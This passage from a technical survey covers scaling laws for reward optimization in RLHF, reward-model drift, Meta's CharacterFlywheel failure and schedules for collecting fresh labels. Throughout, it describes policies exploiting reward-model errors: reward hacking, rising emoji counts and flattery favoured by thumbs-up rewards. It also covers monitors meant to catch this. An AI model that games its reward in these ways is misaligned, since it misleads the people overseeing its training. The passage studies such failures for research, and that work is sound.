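*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) supplies the missing relation between the number of labels and the distance. It reduces the problem to selection from a fixed collection of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is admissible for a given prompt, meaning that it would count as an answer to it, with probability $p$.

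An overseer then labels $M$ pairs of responses. Whoever chooses the pairs knows neither the rewards nor the prompt that will come later. The starting policy picks an admissible response without regard to reward, so it earns $\mu$ on average. The trained policy has all $M$ labels and can use them in any way, as long as its choices stay within an average of $K$ nats of the starting policy. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average gain $\Delta$ obeys

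$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part with $K$ follows from how rarely the starting policy produces a very good response. That policy does not depend on the rewards, so the rewards of its responses follow the original normal distribution. A standard inequality from information theory limits how far an average can rise when a distribution shifts by $K$ nats. Here the limit is $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$, and minimizing over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This explains why Gao's curves start as straight lines, since $d=\sqrt{K}$.

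The part with $M$ comes from counting. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different responses, of which on average at most $2pM$ are admissible. The labels contain no information about any other response, so the policy's expected value on those is only $\mu$. Even with perfect knowledge of the labelled responses, the policy could do no better than pick the best admissible one. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly with the number of draws. The tallest of 100 random people is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average height, and the tallest of 10,000 about 3.9. For $m$ draws the average maximum is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean, which has the same form as the bound.

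Neither argument depends on the type of reward model or the training algorithm. Label noise cannot raise the ceiling, because the policy in the counting argument already has perfect knowledge of every labelled response.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come fairly close to the ceiling. The overseer compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which produces a complete ranking, and the policy picks the best admissible response. Because the logarithm of $\sqrt{M}$ is half that of $M$, this guarantees a gain within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the ceiling when $M$ is large. If the labels are noisy, the policy can rank responses by the share of comparisons they won, and the loss from errors shrinks as the set of responses grows.

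The table shows this calculation for $p=1$, where every labelled response is a possible answer to every prompt. The last column gives the average gain from the full-ranking scheme with no limit on how far the policy can move.

| Labels | $\log(1+2M)$, in nats | Ceiling on the gain | Gain from ranking a smaller set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8.3 | 4.1σ | 2.3σ, from 63 responses |
| 60,000 | 11.7 | 4.8σ | 2.9σ, from 346 responses |
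| 1,400,000 | 14.8 | 5.4σ | 3.4σ, from 1,673 responses |

The early summarisation datasets had about 60,000 labels, and Meta collected about 1.4 million for Llama 2. The larger budget requires 23 times as many labels and raises the ceiling by 13%. A smaller $p$ lowers the ceiling at every budget. For example, if only one labelled response in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt, 60,000 labels allow a gain of at most 3.8σ.

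Based on the bound, Aouad and colleagues advise letting the policy move until $K$ is close to $\log(pM)$. A much smaller $K$ leaves some of the labels' value unused, while a much larger one brings no further gain and, they warn, risks overoptimization. Under this advice, a team with ten times as many labels should allow only about 2.3 more nats.

However, the theory predicts that gold reward levels off at that point, while Gao and colleagues measured a fall. The proof that the ceiling is nearly attainable uses an ideal proxy, whose score for each response is the best possible estimate of its gold reward given the labels. Optimising a policy further against this score never lowers gold reward on average. The fall must therefore come from real reward models making confident mistakes, and the bound does not describe how fast gold reward falls.

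### 300,000 simulated labels

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with larger and newer models than Gao's. The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron family, and the proxies were versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers split each prompt's responses into 300 pairs, giving 300,000 comparisons in all, and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons.

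To measure the gain, they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and used each proxy to pick the best of $n$, with $n$ up to 8,192 (about 8 nats). For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold reward at any $n$. They then fitted curves of the form $a+b\,f(M)$, with several choices of $f$, to ten proxies trained on different numbers of labels. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $R^2$ was 0.992 for $\sqrt{\log M}$, 0.990 for $\log M$, 0.803 for $\sqrt{M}$ and 0.571 for $M$.

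The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to the number of labels, or to its square root. It distinguishes $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$ much less clearly. If the two curves are matched at 600 and 300,000 labels, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, $\log M$ fits slightly better, at 0.954 against 0.951. Statistical tests favour $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies, and the theory predicts it, so it is more likely to be right. The choice makes little practical difference. With 100 times as many labels as the largest dataset, $\sqrt{\log M}$ predicts 59% more improvement beyond the 600-label proxy, and $\log M$ predicts 74% more.

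The shape also held under two changes to the setup. In one, the researchers drew labels at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed about a third of them. The fits were a little looser, with $R^2$ between 0.947 and 0.963 for the two smaller proxies. In the other, instead of using best-of-n, they reweighted the 8,192 responses to favour those with high scores, which approximates the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The results were almost the same.

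These results show little sign of Gao's threshold. The ten proxies are evenly spaced in $\sqrt{\log M}$, so about three had 2,000 labels or fewer, and a long flat stretch at that end would have made the fit poor. Newer pretrained models may need fewer comparisons before they start to improve.

Another reason the low end is hard to interpret is that the numbers of labels, prompts and training steps all rise together in this experiment. The reward models trained in batches of 600 comparisons, so the one with 600 labels made a single training step, on responses to two prompts. Gao's comparison of four passes with four times the data suggests that extra steps would not have replaced extra labels, but Aouad and colleagues did not check this for their own models.

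### Where the theory is too simple

The weakest part of the model is the assumption that rewards are independent. Under this assumption, a label on one response gives no information about any other, but reward models are useful because they generalise. In the experiment, the test prompts did not appear in the training data, so the proxies had labels for hardly any of the responses they ranked. Taken literally, the theory would predict almost no gain. Aouad and colleagues treat $p$ as a rough measure of how well labels carry over from one prompt to another, which is reasonable, but nobody has measured $p$ for a real dataset.

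An actual reward model could therefore exceed the ceilings of 4.8σ and 5.4σ. If it learned a general rule, such as a preference for accurate summaries, it could recognise that a response is better than any in its training data. The fits also do not test the constants, because $a$ and $b$ were free to take any value. The experiment supports the slow growth with the number of labels but does not establish the level of the ceiling.

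Real rewards also depart from the normal distribution. For the four test prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold rewards were skewed, with a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones, so selecting the best of many responses would gain somewhat less than the theory allows. The logarithmic shape still seems to hold, at least over the range they tested.

How the labels are spread across prompts may matter more. Three hundred comparisons per prompt is unusual, since InstructGPT's labellers ranked responses to each prompt only once. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of enlarging a reward model's training set on 11,000 mathematics problems. They either increased the number of solutions per problem from 5 to 40, or kept 40 solutions per problem and increased the number of problems from an eighth of the set to all of it. For the same amount of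 data, more problems consistently produced a better reward model than more solutions. They describe the improvement from added problems as nearly linear, which is faster than logarithmic, but they tested only an eightfold range and one subject. Spreading 300,000 labels over 300,000 prompts might well have supported more optimization than putting them on 1,000 prompts.

Aouad and colleagues used simulated labels rather than human ones in these experiments, and they did not train a policy. They also chose each proxy's best $n$ by looking at the gold reward, which a developer with human labellers cannot do at every step. The bound assumes that whoever picks the pairs doesn't know the rewards, so it doesn't apply to a team that uses early labels to decide which responses to compare next. Such a team could do better than the bound suggests.

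### From distance to samples

If labels limit how far a policy can usefully move, the number of policy samples matters mainly because it determines how far the policy has moved. Experiments by Gao et al. support this. When they varied the KL penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, and a penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They caution that this result could be sensitive to training settings.

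Without a penalty, the KL divergence in those experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps, so $d$ grew in proportion to the steps and, with a fixed batch size, to the samples. Combined with the 2026 bound, this gives a rough rule that the useful KL divergence grows with $\log M$ and the useful number of samples with $\sqrt{\log M}$. A team that went from 60,000 labels to 1.4 million could then use about 13% more samples, and its samples per label would fall about 20-fold.

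This is only a guide to the direction of the effect, because it combines a theory of ideal selection with measurements from PPO. But it suggests that no single ratio of samples to labels suits every project, and that the ratio should fall as label budgets grow. Llama 2's PPO stage had a low ratio, as one would expect with that many labels.

Distances in nats also aren't directly comparable across algorithms. PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, since many changes to a policy add divergence without affecting quality. A limit of 12 nats that suits best-of-n could therefore be far too strict for PPO. Gao and colleagues found that PPO and best-of-n look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, with PPO peaking at a higher gold reward. Hou and colleagues found a similar difference in divergence between PPO and GRPO, a variant that scores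 each response against others to the same prompt. GRPO moved the policy much further from its starting point than PPO did, yet the two performed about equally well on benchmarks.

Hou et al. give the clearest evidence of what extra samples add when the labels stay fixed, though they measure success by benchmark results instead of a gold model. They trained a 9-billion-parameter policy with PPO, using 4 or 16 responses per prompt and the same number of updates. Before reinforcement learning, the policy averaged 50.7 over five benchmarks. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model, the average rose to 52.3 with 4 responses and 53.0 with 16. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, it rose to 53.5 and 53.6. Quadrupling the samples per label therefore added 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and 0.1 with the larger. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, 16 responses gave markedly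 worse results than fewer did.

More prompts didn't help much either. In runs with over 200,000 prompts, the proxy reward climbed steadily, but scores on mathematics and coding rose quickly at the start and then almost stopped improving. The policy's own limits may explain part of this plateau. The runs also don't test preference labels alone, because the reward models learned partly from correct and incorrect answers. Still, the plateau is consistent with a fixed set of judgements giving little more useful guidance after the early part of training.

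A stronger policy seems to gain less from a given reward model. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, Hou and colleagues measured average gains on reasoning tasks of 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy and 1.9% for one with 200 billion. Gao's 6-billion-parameter policy improved less than his 1.2-billion-parameter one, although both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Larger policies started from a higher level and had less to gain, but they did not exploit the reward model's errors any sooner.

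Developers of large models have set such limits in practice. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a final stage of reinforcement learning with 1,700 steps. Automatic checks of mathematics and code supplied rewards throughout, but the researchers used preference-based reward models only in the last 400 steps, because they found that longer use "may lead to reward hacking", in which the policy earns high scores by exploiting errors. The reward model for helpfulness was trained on 66,000 pairs judged by another model, DeepSeek-V3, instead of people. If the batch size stayed at the 512 samples of the earlier stage, those 400 steps produced about 205,000 samples, or at most 3.1 for each pair. The true ratio is lower, because some samples were mathematics and coding answers or went to a separate safety model.

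Fresh labels can extend the limit, and Gao and colleagues adapt their formula to several rounds of labelling. With a fixed set, a team still has to find the turning point without a gold model. To do this, Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained the policy against one and used the other only to monitor it. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the monitoring model gave lower scores. The gap was smaller for larger reward models. Both models can share the same mistakes, so agreement between them doesn't prove that the policy is still improving. But if the ceiling grows as slowly as Aouad and colleagues believe, reducing the training set from 60,000 labels to 30,000 for this split lowers the ceiling by only 3%.

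## How a reward model loses accuracy as the policy changes

A reward model learns from responses that one version of the policy wrote, then scores the responses of every later version. In the beach-post example, labellers compare summaries by the initial policy. The reward model learns which features set the preferred summaries apart, such as mentioning the request for advice. Policy training makes that feature more common until nearly every summary has it. The reward model must then rank summaries that differ in ways that were rare among the summaries the labellers compared.

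Training also selects for the reward model's errors, as in Gao's experiments, and these can make up a growing share of the score as the policy changes. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed across responses, and the error has half the standard deviation of quality. Error then accounts for a fifth of the amount by which high-scoring responses beat the average score. If errors on unfamiliar text grow until they vary as much as quality does, that share rises to half. The share can rise even if the errors stay the same size, because a better policy produces fewer bad responses, so quality varies less.

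*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that more labels on the initial policy's outputs do not fully solve this. A reward model of limited capacity can't match the labellers everywhere, so it fits best where the labelled text is most common. Even with unlimited labels, the best fit to the initial policy's outputs is generally not the best fit to a later policy's. In the paper's toy experiment, responses are points on a plane, the true reward is a bumpy surface, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. The model ranked points near the starting policy well, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the policy's true reward rose and then declined.

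### Few labels at the top of the range

Training aims for excellent responses, but the initial policy rarely writes them, so few comparisons include them. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They attribute the drop to a lack of data in the high-scoring range.

That is probably only part of the cause, since two excellent responses are also harder to tell apart, as with the near-ties in Llama 2's later batches. Fresh labels can cover a kind of text that is new to the reward model, but they don't make close comparisons easier. Bai's final reward model matched crowdworkers' choices on 74% of test comparisons from early models, 70% from best-of-n sampling and 67% from policies that had been through reinforcement learning, even though it had trained on comparisons from all three.

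The instructions to labellers can also leave the data with few high-scoring responses. To find harmful behaviour, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and choose the more harmful of two responses to continue the conversation. The data therefore contained little guidance on how to reply thoughtfully to a dangerous request. Early policies reached the extreme upper end of the labelled range for harmlessness by being overly cautious, for example by recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their helpfulness scores were still well inside the labelled range.

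### Fifteen versions of a chat model at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed record of how reward models lose accuracy in a commercial product. It describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed them between January 2024 and April 2025, and launched the product publicly after the seventh. In each cycle, annotators compared responses in recent conversations and chose the more engaging one. Meta added these comparisons to its data, retrained the reward models and used them to train the next version.

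The table shows how often reward models from four dates in 2024 agreed with annotators who had read a finished conversation and compared two possible replies.

| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
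| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Meta's reward models were right 55.5% to 61.9% of the time on batches collected after their training data, compared with 50% for guessing. Once Meta added a batch to the training data, accuracy on that batch rose to between 72% and 74%. Accuracy was lower when annotators chatted with the character themselves and judged each reply as it came. It ranged from 50% to 55% on later batches and from 61% to 67% on the newest batch in the training data.

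A reward model lost most of its advantage over guessing within a month. The October model beat chance by 22 points on its own month's comparisons and by less than 6 on November's. But the loss did not keep growing, since the September model did no worse on December's comparisons than on October's. If the changing policy were the only cause, accuracy should have kept falling as new versions appeared.

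The batches differed in content as well as in the policy that produced them. Meta drew new conversations from current traffic each time, revised its questions to annotators and added features such as image generation after the launch. Later batches also did little to improve accuracy on earlier ones, so Nie and colleagues concluded that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences. The table therefore shows the total effect of a month or two of change in a live product, and how much of that effect came from changes in the policy is unknown.

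The figures of 72% to 74% may also be too high. In describing the table, Nie and colleagues don't say whether they kept the tested comparisons out of training. In a separate experiment with held-out test data, training on comparisons from user traffic barely raised accuracy on a single annotator's choices, from 59.0% to at most 60.2%, and raised it from 66.8% to 71.0% on choices that three annotators made unanimously. The gains of 12 to 17 points from adding a batch are much larger, so some of that improvement could be memorisation.

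### The failure of version 12

Before a release, Meta checks how often a reward model scores the new version's responses above the old version's. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on user traffic, above that range, but fewer than half (43.7%) on internal traffic, which comes from staff and contractors. Nie and colleagues describe these figures in one place as results on two sets of prompts and in another as results from two reward models.

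Results from a week-long test with real users matched the second measure better. Engagement depth, the amount of activity among people who used the characters, fell by 2.9%. Engagement breadth, roughly how regularly people used them, rose by 0.05%. Version 11 had raised depth by 18.2% and breadth by 4.5%. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had moved the policy into a region where the reward model was unreliable. One symptom was a sharp rise in emojis in versions 11 and 12.

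Meta now keeps reward-model win rates below 65% and aims for 60%. Versions 13 to 15 followed this rule and engagement recovered, but the evidence for the exact figure is weak. It comes from one failure at 70.7%, and Meta also changed its annotation guidelines and data mix after version 12.

Retraining the reward model would not have solved the whole problem. In a later experiment, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the responses before scoring them, so the reward model could not favour emojis. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

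Prompts can also become outdated for a similar reason. Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions. Each prompt included the conversation so far, much of which a model had written. The model trained on recent prompts achieved 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. Bai's group had earlier found the same problem. Their reward model overestimated how much crowdworkers would like later policies, and a good part of the error came from scoring replies to old conversations instead of ones the new policies had conducted.

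Meta's target was engagement, which differs from helpfulness and users' wellbeing. Nie and colleagues found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up learns to reward flattery. A reward model could predict engagement perfectly and still reinforce bad behavior. But live engagement gave Meta a check that did not depend on the reward model, and few developers have one on that scale.

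### Two reward models from separate halves of the data

A developer without millions of users can instead hold back some labels to monitor training. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used the second model to check the first as they trained policies against it. They did this with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 policy samples, or just over two for each of the roughly 70,000 labels in a half, and then began to diverge.

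The policies could write at most 32 tokens per response in these runs, so they had little room to exploit a preference for length. The two scores might have diverged sooner with longer responses.

Bai and colleagues varied the size of the models in this test but not the number of labels, so it does not show how much later the scores would have parted with more data. The closest evidence is a formula they fitted to the accuracy of reward models with $P$ parameters trained on $D$ helpfulness comparisons:

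$$\text{accuracy}\approx 0.72+0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}}+0.015\log\frac{D}{8\times10^{4}}$$

With natural logarithms, doubling the number of comparisons adds one percentage point of accuracy, and making the model ten times larger adds 1.6. These gains are on comparisons like those in the training data, so they provide little evidence about accuracy on the outputs of a policy that has moved away from that data.

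The reward can stay accurate for a whole run, at least on questions with definite answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers had an answer key for all 25,600 samples in each run, so they could track the judge's errors directly. The gap between reward and truth stayed flat, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. But the runs were a sixth as long as the period in which Bai's two scores agreed, and the policy was small, with 1.7 billion parameters.

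### Signs that a reward model is out of date

KL divergence is the warning sign that takes the least extra computation, because training already computes it for the penalty. However, it does not show whether the reward model misjudges the policy's current outputs, it misses changes in the prompts, and a limit that suits one algorithm may not suit another. Staying within a limit also does not improve the reward model's scores. *Controllable AI* (2026) notes that a KL penalty limits drift but does not repair a stale reward.

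An implausibly high win rate takes almost as little effort to detect, since the check needs only the old and new models' responses to the same prompts. Deciding which win rates are implausible is harder, especially for a new project, which would lack the history of releases that Meta had for comparison. A win-rate limit also raises a false alarm when a model really has improved a lot, and it misses a reward model whose errors raise the win rate only modestly.

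Another option, which needs more computing, is an ensemble of reward models trained from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. If their scores for a response differ widely, at least some of them must be wrong. Scoring with five models takes about five times the computing of scoring with one, but no labels have to be held back. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods that use this uncertainty during training by penalising samples whose scores are unreliable. An ensemble misses errors that all its models share. If the labelled data favoured emojis, for example, every model could overrate them and the scores would still be close together.

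Bai's held-out reward model is a more independent check because it is trained on different labels. However, it leaves the main reward model with only half the training data, and it can miss errors that come from the policies and crowdworkers common to both halves. It also detects problems late, because the two models' scores diverge only once the policy has started to exploit the difference between them.

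None of these signs involves a person looking at the policy's current outputs. A more direct check is to label a small random sample of them and see how often the reward model agrees. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is just under five percentage points, so a fall in accuracy from 74% to 60% would usually show up. At five minutes per comparison, the check takes about eight hours of work, which is little for a large project. When each comparison takes an expert over an hour, the check takes more than 100 hours, and the other signs, which take less work, become useful for deciding when to run it.

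### Corrections without new labels

Some researchers have tried to keep the reward model accurate without asking anyone for more judgements. The method in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reuses the old comparisons but gives more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. In the ideal form, the weight of a comparison is

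$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as the initial one to write the first response and half as likely to write the second, the comparison gets a weight of 1.5. After every 100,000 samples, the researchers retrained the reward model with the new weights. They also reset the KL penalty so that it measured distance from the current policy instead of the initial one.

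They tested this with 278,496 comparisons labelled by a gold model, or about one label per policy sample. For a summarisation policy with a billion parameters, the gold model preferred 62.9% of the summaries to the reference with ordinary PPO and 73.6% with two retrainings. On a chatbot task with a different policy, the share rose from 66.1% to 69.5%. The extra training increased the total time from 549 to 653 minutes.

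The reweighting probably contributed little to these gains. Raw weights vary enormously for whole responses, so the researchers capped the ratio at 10 and raised it to the power 0.001. This increased a comparison's weight by at most 0.23%, and reduced it by only 2% if the policy had become a billion times less likely to produce that comparison. The researchers' control experiment also suggests that reweighting had little effect. In a single run, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with the reset penalty and the original reward model won 67.5%, and the full method with one retraining won 68.6%. The original reward model could evidently still guide the policy beyond the point where the penalty had held it before the reset.

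Reweighting is also limited to changing how much each labelled response counts. Other methods use the policy's new outputs. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) continually adapts the reward model to the latest responses during PPO, and reports faster training and better results on a separate safety test.

Huang and colleagues give the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal activations behind each response. After each training step, they take the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt and use them as a labelled pair to update a small part of the reward model. The reward model's accuracy on a standard preference test set rose from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%. They also tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with a reference model's. The length-adjusted win rate of a 3-billion-parameter policy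 trained with GRPO rose from 22.7% to 25.8%.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, got a smaller gain from Huang's method when they used the same policy with a different reward model and reference. The adjusted win rate rose from 16.3% to 17.5%, but the unadjusted one fell from 24.4% to 21.1%. Their own method uses the reward model to predict the average score for each prompt, then treats new responses that score well above it as good examples and those well below it as bad ones. This raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. Further training on existing preference data raised it to 76.4%, so the policy's new outputs added about one point.

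Such methods are weak because the reward model supplies its own labels. If it overrates emojis, it will mark the response with more of them as the winner, and training on that label will reinforce the mistake. Wang and colleagues filter out unclear cases to reduce this risk, but a filter based on the model's own scores can't remove a confident error. When they replaced the predicted average with the simple average of each group's scores, accuracy fell to about 69%, well below its starting level. They tested only models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, mostly with automatic benchmarks and language-model judges, and acknowledge that studies with people would be stronger evidence.

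## How often fresh labels are collected

New human labels on the policy's current outputs can correct errors that a reward model would otherwise carry forward, but collecting them takes human time and usually interrupts training. Large projects with published schedules mostly collect labels in batches, an approach between offline and online labelling. Meta collected a new batch every week for Llama 2 and roughly every month for its character models.

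### Twenty reward models in one run

Ziegler and colleagues tried both extremes. In their online runs, the number of labels they wanted before the policy wrote its $n$th sample was

$$l(n)=L_0+(L-L_0)\left[1-\left(1-\frac{n}{S}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $L_0$ is the number of labels collected before policy training, $L$ is the total number of labels by the end and $S$ is the total number of samples, which was two million. Halfway through the run, $n/S$ is one half and the bracket equals three quarters, so three quarters of the later labels should already have been collected. A run that starts with 10,000 labels and ends with 60,000 would need 47,500 by its midpoint.

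The labeling rate starts at twice its average and falls steadily to zero. This makes sense because a label can affect only the samples that come after it, so earlier labels can influence more of the run.

The researchers trained the reward model once before the policy's first sample and 19 more times during the run, at equal intervals in the label count. Each time, they started from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. The system tried to keep at least 1,000 questions waiting so that the labellers always had work.

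Equal intervals in the label count correspond to very different amounts of policy training. If the later labels are divided equally among the 20 reward models, the first model scores about 51,000 samples before it is replaced, and the last scores about 447,000. In the example above, 2,500 new labels arrive between retrainings, so the number of samples scored per new label rises from about 20 to about 180 over the run.

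Some of the labels also served as a progress check. The labeller saw two responses from the initial policy and two from the current one, and the current policy's share of wins measured its improvement. These labels were then added to the training data, so the check took no extra human time.

Online labelling made no clear difference on the style tasks. When both models were trained on 5,000 labels, readers preferred the online model's text 50% of the time for positive sentiment and 52% for vivid description. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks need little data, since pretrained language models can learn to recognise sentiment from few examples. The policies also stayed close to their starting point, because the researchers adjusted the KL penalty to hold the divergence at 6 or 10 nats.

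On summarisation, readers preferred the online model to the offline one when each was trained with 60,000 labels. The online model won 64% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles, according to the paper's results table, although the introduction gives 71% for Reddit. The offline model's summaries were also often inaccurate.

Even the lower figure would be a useful gain, but much of it may be due to chance. Repeating a run with human labellers is expensive, and results varied considerably between runs. On Reddit posts, for example, readers 60% of the time preferred a model trained online with 30,000 labels to one trained online with 60,000. Having fewer labels probably didn't improve the model, so differences of this size can evidently arise by chance. On ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, the online model led by about 3 points on news but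 only 0.1 on Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues accept that the gap could be largely noise.

### Why continuous labelling lost out to batches

Ziegler and colleagues got their best summaries from online labelling but decided to use batches in future. One reason was that labelling, reward-model training and policy training all ran together, so a bug in any of them broke the whole system. The researchers also found it hard to improve one part at a time, and often had to switch to offline training to find a fault.

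Quality control was a more serious problem. By the time the checks identified a careless labeller, some of that person's answers might already have been used to train the reward model. The researchers often noticed drops in quality only after a run had finished. They partly blame this for their summarisers' tendency to copy whole sentences, which they failed to catch and penalise in time.

Collecting labels in batches keeps the reward model unchanged while the policy trains, and leaves time between batches to check the labels and work on the reward model separately. But the reward model gets steadily more out of date during each round. Ziegler and colleagues cite an earlier study of dialogue systems in which batched and online training performed about equally well in simulation.

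### Weekly batches at Anthropic

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected helpfulness comparisons in three phases. The first produced 44,000 comparisons of responses from an assistant that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. The second added 52,000 comparisons of best-of-n outputs, usually the best of 16. In the third, crowdworkers compared responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning, which the team replaced roughly every week for about five weeks. This phase added 22,000 comparisons, or about 4,400 a week.

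At each update, the team mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, trained new reward models on the combined set, and trained new policies against those reward models. It did not continue training the previous week's policy.

Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so labels collected only on the latest policy might cover a narrow range of text. To limit this, Bai and colleagues showed crowdworkers several policies at once, from different updates and different points in training. The researchers could also see which versions people preferred.

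Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models from the weekly programme to earlier ones, but those models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore compared two 52-billion-parameter policies trained with identical settings. They trained one policy's reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from the first phase and the other's on about 15,000 from each of the three phases, so both had roughly the same number of labels. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

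This is good evidence that labels on better outputs are more useful than the same number of labels on the initial policy's outputs. It is weaker evidence for weekly updates. A third of the mixed data came from best-of-n sampling, which needed no reinforcement learning, and a single refresh might have produced much of the gain. The newer comparisons also came with newer prompts, which the team used in policy training, and Bai and colleagues think the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved during the project.

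### Two rounds of tower building

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar cycle that DeepMind researchers tried with agents that move around a simulated 3D house. A person tells the agent to do something, such as put a tissue roll on the bathtub, and the agent tries to do it. Raters later watch a recording and mark moments of progress or error, on average 14 in each five-minute episode. The reward model learns to score the situation after a positive mark higher than the situation before it. The researchers chose this format because two whole episodes usually differ too much to compare easily.

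The team tested repeated labelling on one task, building a tower. In the first round, people played 55,000 episodes with an agent that had learned only by imitating humans. Raters marked the recordings, and the team used them to train a reward model and then a better agent. In the second round, people played 66,000 episodes with the better agent. The team added these episodes to the first set and retrained both models from their original weights. Each round improved the agent, and after the second it scored higher than human players on the team's tower-building test.

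The second round more than doubled the amount of data, and there was no comparison with 121,000 episodes all from the first agent, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from fresh behaviour and how much from more labels. The schedule was also time-consuming. If the tower episodes lasted five minutes like the others, the two rounds took about 10,000 hours of play before anyone marked a recording.

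### The predicted gain from extra rounds

Gao and colleagues extend their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate what extra rounds should add. With one round, the gain in gold reward at distance $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, is $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$. Suppose a team covers the same distance in $k$ equal rounds, with new labels and a new reward model for each. Every round covers $d/k$, so the total gain is

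$$R_k(d)=k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

The extra gain over a single round is $\beta d\log k$. All of it comes from reducing the errors behind $\beta$, which the reward model makes on text unlike the labelled data. Fresh labels don't reduce the chance errors behind $\alpha$, which each new reward model will also make.

To find the new peak, set the slope to zero:

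$$\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k-\beta=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d_k^*=k\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R_k(d_k^*)=\beta d_k^*$$

The best distance and the gain at that distance are both $k$ times as large as with one round. The KL divergence at the peak is $k^2$ times as large. The table again uses the made-up values $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=0.1$.

| Rounds | Best distance | KL divergence there, in nats | Gain there | Gain if the policy stops at 7.4 |
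|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 55 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 14.8 | 218 | 1.48 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 29.6 | 874 | 2.96 | 1.76 |

Even a team that did not let its policy move any further would more than double its gain with four rounds.

By this calculation, extra rounds would let a team train for longer without relying more heavily on each label. If each round needs a label set of the same size, $k$ rounds use $k$ times as many labels. In Gao's experiments, distance grew roughly in proportion to the number of samples, so moving $k$ times as far takes $k$ times as many samples. The number of samples per label therefore stays the same.

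The derivation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. Gao and colleagues warn that the result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds. At a fixed distance, the predicted gain grows without limit as the rounds get shorter, which is impossible. This happens because the original formula fails near zero distance, and a policy that trains in many tiny rounds never leaves that region.

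### Four rounds with simulated labels

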